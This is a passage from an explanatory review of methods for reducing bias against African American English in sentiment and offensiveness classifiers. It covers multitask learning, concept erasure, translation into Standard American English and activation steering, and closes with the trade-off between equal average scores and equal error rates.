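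The word lists used by Groenwold and colleagues gave African American English a lower average sentiment score than Standard American English. But the lists labelled texts in the two dialects negative about equally often, so a new dictionary might change the average scores more than the labels.

The abstract does not specify whether the raters would be AAE speakers, and raters from outside the community could reproduce the scores that the project is meant to replace. Even good ratings of single words would not capture the indignant "come" or the pronoun-like use of "his ass", so the dictionary would also need entries for phrases and rules for grammar.

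A user with a mixed collection of texts also has to decide which ones to score with the AAE dictionary. Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, trained a program to detect AAE. It correctly identified 74 per cent of AAE tweets and 81 per cent of other tweets, but only about 2 per cent of the tweets in their test data had the AAE label. Out of 1,000 such tweets, the program would correctly flag about 15 of the 20 in AAE and wrongly flag about 186 of the other 980, so more than nine in ten of the tweets scored with the AAE dictionary would not be in AAE. Someone who already knows which dialect the texts are in, such as a researcher with interviews of AAE speakers, would not have this problem.

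To reduce bias by mention, a developer can set the score of a term such as "black" to zero. But if this is done only for well-known identity terms, the bias can remain for rarer ones, as happened with the commercial tools.

### Teaching a model about dialect

Adding more AAE to the training data is an obvious remedy for a trained model, though Latimer's small advantage over GPT-4o-mini was weak evidence that this works. Spliethöver and colleagues instead trained a model to recognise dialect as a second task, reasoning that a model that learns to identify the dialect separately is less likely to mistake features of AAE for offensive language.

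The researchers used about 45,000 online posts that people had labelled for offensiveness and four related properties: whether the offence was intentional, whether the post was lewd, whether it targeted a group, and whether the writer belonged to that group. The posts had no dialect labels, so the researchers added them with their detector for African American English. The model has one shared part that processes the text and a separate output for each task. Training alternates between the tasks, so each one shapes the shared part. When using the trained model, the developer keeps only the output of interest.

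The table gives the false positive rates for offensiveness.

| Properties the model learned | AAE | Other English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 37.2% | 19.0% | 18.2 points |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 35.4% | 19.3% | 16.1 points |
| All five properties | 33.1% | 18.1% | 15.0 points |
| All five properties and dialect | 35.3% | 18.9% | 16.4 points |

Training a classifier to predict dialect as well as offensiveness narrowed the gap by about two points. Training it on the five properties together, without dialect, narrowed the gap by about three points, and adding dialect to those five reduced the improvement. More detailed labels therefore helped slightly more than information about dialect, which fits the idea that a coarse definition contributes to bias. But most of the gap remained under every method. The tasks did not include sentiment, and mislabelled AAE posts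 may hide some false positives.

Kondapally and colleagues trained a model to treat the two dialects alike. They had it rate the writers of SAE tweets, then used those ratings as the correct answers for both the SAE tweets and their AAE versions. For a small Llama model, this reduced the bias against AAE in ratings of intelligence, calmness, politeness, sophistication and articulateness. The method assumes that the SAE ratings are right. If a developer used this method to train a sentiment classifier and the SAE version had lost some of the writer's anger, the model would learn to miss that anger in the AAE original.

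### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

Many researchers have tried to remove information about dialect so that the classifier cannot use it. If nobody can tell a tweet's dialect from the numbers the model computes for it (its internal representation), the label cannot depend on the dialect.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, built a benchmark for this that later work adopted. They took tweets from the corpus by Blodgett and colleagues and used the inferred dialect category as a stand-in for the writer's race. They labelled each tweet's sentiment using lists of positive and negative emoji, discarded tweets with emoji from both lists, and deleted the emoji from the rest. Some labels look wrong, such as the positive label for "I can't take Amanda seriously".

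Elazar and Goldberg trained the sentiment model against an adversary, a second program trained to predict the dialect from the model's internal representation. The model learned to predict sentiment while making the adversary fail. By the end, the adversary was right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. But a new program, trained afterwards on the same representations, predicted the dialect correctly 56 per cent of the time, compared with 64.5 per cent when no adversary was used. Accuracy on sentiment fell from 67.4 to 64.7 per cent.

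*Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited*, by Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, re-examined a related experiment from that work, in which the main task was to detect whether a tweet mentions another user. They found that the program trained afterwards did poorly on new data, so it may have learned quirks of one dataset rather than general signs of a group.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, removed the information by geometry. They trained a simple classifier to predict dialect from the representation, which gives a list of weights, w. They then subtracted from each tweet's representation, x, the part that this classifier relied on:

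x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

Here w·x means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Since w·x′ is always zero, the dialect classifier gets the same value for every tweet and can no longer distinguish the dialects. The researchers trained another dialect classifier on what remained, removed its direction too, and repeated this many times. Finally, they retrained the last layer of the sentiment model.

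To see how well this works against a strong bias, they planted one by choosing which tweets to include. In the most extreme version, the data looked like this:

| | Positive emoji | Negative emoji |
|---|---|---|
| AAE tweets | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| SAE tweets | 10,000 | 40,000 |

The data contain 50,000 tweets in each dialect and 50,000 of each sentiment, but 80 per cent of the AAE tweets are positive and 80 per cent of the SAE tweets are negative. Training on these data therefore strongly favours using dialect as a shortcut to predict sentiment. The gap in the next table is the difference between the dialects in how often the model finds the correct sentiment.

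| AAE share of positive tweets | Gap before removal | Gap after removal | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.16 | 76% | 75% |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 78% | 74% |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.24 | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 0.45 | 0.15 | 84% | 67% |

With the strongest planted bias, removal cut the gap by two thirds, but accuracy fell by 17 points to 67 per cent. Some of that accuracy had probably come from a shortcut, because the test tweets probably had the same imbalance as the training tweets. This would also explain why accuracy rose as the planted bias grew. Still, 67 per cent is below the 75 per cent on balanced data, so the procedure probably removed some information about sentiment too. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) describes a later version of the benchmark with balanced test data, where the shortcut does not raise accuracy.

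The planted bias ties AAE to positive sentiment, the reverse of the disadvantage that most studies of AAE have found. A smaller gap in the bottom row shows that the method can remove an association that researchers planted. The top row, where they planted nothing, is more informative about gaps with other causes, and there the gap shrank only from 0.19 to 0.16. The labels come from emoji, so a model that reads a tweet correctly still counts as wrong if the tweet's writer used the emoji ironically.

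Ravfogel and colleagues' method also hides information only from simple, linear classifiers. When they removed gender from word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting gender fell from 100 to 49 per cent, but a small neural network still recovered it 85 per cent of the time. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that several later methods leaked information in the same way, and designed one to hide it from more powerful classifiers.

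Removing more demographic information does not steadily narrow the gap in labels. In one series of tests in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a program's accuracy at recovering race fell from 74 to 63 per cent, while the gap between the groups in positive labels stayed at 0.10. The gap dropped to 0.03 only when that accuracy fell to 57 per cent, at which point sentiment accuracy also fell, from about 73 to 69 per cent.

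There is a reason to expect such a loss. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) prove that an attribute can be removed perfectly without other loss under certain conditions, including that the attribute be statistically independent of everything else in the text. AAE does not meet that condition. Habitual "be" marks the dialect and also tells the reader that something happens regularly, and the indignant "come" conveys feeling. A classifier that cannot detect AAE may also interpret "his ass" by the rules of SAE. Sap and colleagues' annotators called fewer AAE tweets offensive when they knew the dialect, which suggests that hiding it could sometimes make matters worse.

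### Translating AAE into SAE

A developer can translate AAE into SAE before classifying it, which leaves the model unchanged. Klisura and colleagues did this in 2025 for a system that answers questions about privacy policies. The July 2026 audit, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, objects that translation adds another model and erases the dialect instead of making the classifier fairer to it. The objection is strongest when a program sends the rewritten text back to the user, since Black users have described such corrections as hurtful. If the translation is used only to produce a score, nobody has to see it, but it can still lose meaning.

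Of the 5,614 posts that the audit's tweet classifier labelled neutral in AAE, 949 became positive and 833 became negative in the audit's own SAE translations. Translation therefore lowered many scores as well as raising others. Without reference labels, nobody can say how many of the changes were corrections. A translator that softens insults will turn some angry posts neutral, which narrows the gap in labels by hiding anger the writer expressed.

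Translators can also refuse to translate a post. The one in the audit blocked ten of 17,495 posts, mainly for sexual content involving minors or for violent insults. That is a tiny share, but a company that sorts messages by anger would particularly want violent messages labeled.

### Steering a running model

The audit's own remedy, activation steering, changes a language model's internal numbers while it processes a text, without retraining it. The researchers proceeded in three steps:

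1. They ran the model on 7,000 matched pairs and, at each layer, subtracted the numbers for the SAE version from those for the AAE version. The average difference gives a direction that points from SAE towards AAE.
2. They looked for the layers that matter most. Using 1,200 other AAE sentences, they scrambled the dialect features, restored the original numbers at one layer at a time, and measured how far this moved the model towards continuing the sentence in AAE. They kept the four layers with the largest effect.
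3. Whenever the model ran, they added the direction to its numbers at those four layers, with more weight on the more important ones. They chose the overall strength for each model on 1,000 further pairs.

The main aim was to make models continue AAE text in AAE instead of "correcting" it. Steering made them choose the AAE continuation 18 to 24 percentage points more often when the preceding text was in AAE. The researchers also tested sentiment labels on 2,000 held-out pairs. The table shows the share of pairs in which both versions got the same label, with no remedy and with each of four remedies.

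| Model | No change | Instruction | Four examples | Extra training | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Phi-3 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The instruction was to treat AAE and SAE as equivalent and judge only the meaning. Steering worked best for every model, but for Mistral and Llama, four examples in the prompt achieved more than half of steering's gain. The comparison with extra training is less useful because the researchers trained the models to continue text in the matching dialect, not to label sentiment.

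Higher agreement does not mean more accurate labels, since a model that labeled every post neutral would have perfect agreement (1.00). Steering adds the same direction to the AAE and SAE versions, so it does not bring them closer together at the first layer it changes. The extra agreement has to come from later processing, and one possibility is that the steered model uses one label more often. The audit does not report how often the model used each label after steering or whether the labels were right. The sentiment labels that AAE speakers gave to 2,000 tweets would allow a partial check of accuracy.

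Steering had small side effects on SAE for most models. The exception was Phi-3, whose perplexity on SAE text (a measure of how badly a model predicts the text) rose by 19 per cent. At the highest strength tested, Phi-4 chose the SAE continuation after SAE text only 68 per cent of the time, down from 89 per cent, so the researchers used a lower strength for it. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. Steering requires access to a model's internal numbers, so customers who use a company's model over the internet usually cannot apply it themselves.

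### Equal averages or equal errors

These experiments use different measures of success, and a remedy that improves one can worsen another. Suppose a researcher collects 100 AAE posts and 100 SAE posts during a month when a clinic closes in a mostly Black neighbourhood. Unhappy people wrote 40 of the AAE posts and 20 of the SAE posts. A classifier gives −1 to posts it classifies as unhappy and +1 to the rest.

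| | AAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier: average score | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Perfect classifier: posts labelled wrongly | 0 | 0 |
| Equalised classifier: average score | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Equalised classifier: posts labelled wrongly | 10 | 10 |

The perfect classifier's average scores differ between the two groups because the writers' feelings differ. To equalise the averages with as few changes as possible, a developer has to relabel ten unhappy AAE posts as fine and ten contented SAE posts as unhappy. The average scores then look fair, but the classifier misses a quarter of the unhappy AAE writers.

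The conflict is general. If a classifier has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate for both groups, then:

gap in negative labels = (share of AAE writers who are unhappy − share of SAE writers who are unhappy) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The gap is zero only if the groups are equally unhappy or if the classifier labels contented and unhappy writers as unhappy at the same rate, which would make it useless. Elazar and Goldberg prove that completely hiding the dialect guarantees equal label rates and equal error rates in their setup, but their balanced data contain the same share of positive tweets in each dialect. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that their method is not designed to ensure either kind of equality.

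A researcher who wants to know whether one neighbourhood is unhappier than another cannot require a classifier to give both the same average score, because that would assume they are equally happy. Requiring equal error rates allows for a real difference, but measuring those rates takes trustworthy labels, ideally from the writers themselves. With matched pairs, the two goals don't conflict, so a developer can aim for both equal scores and equal error rates.
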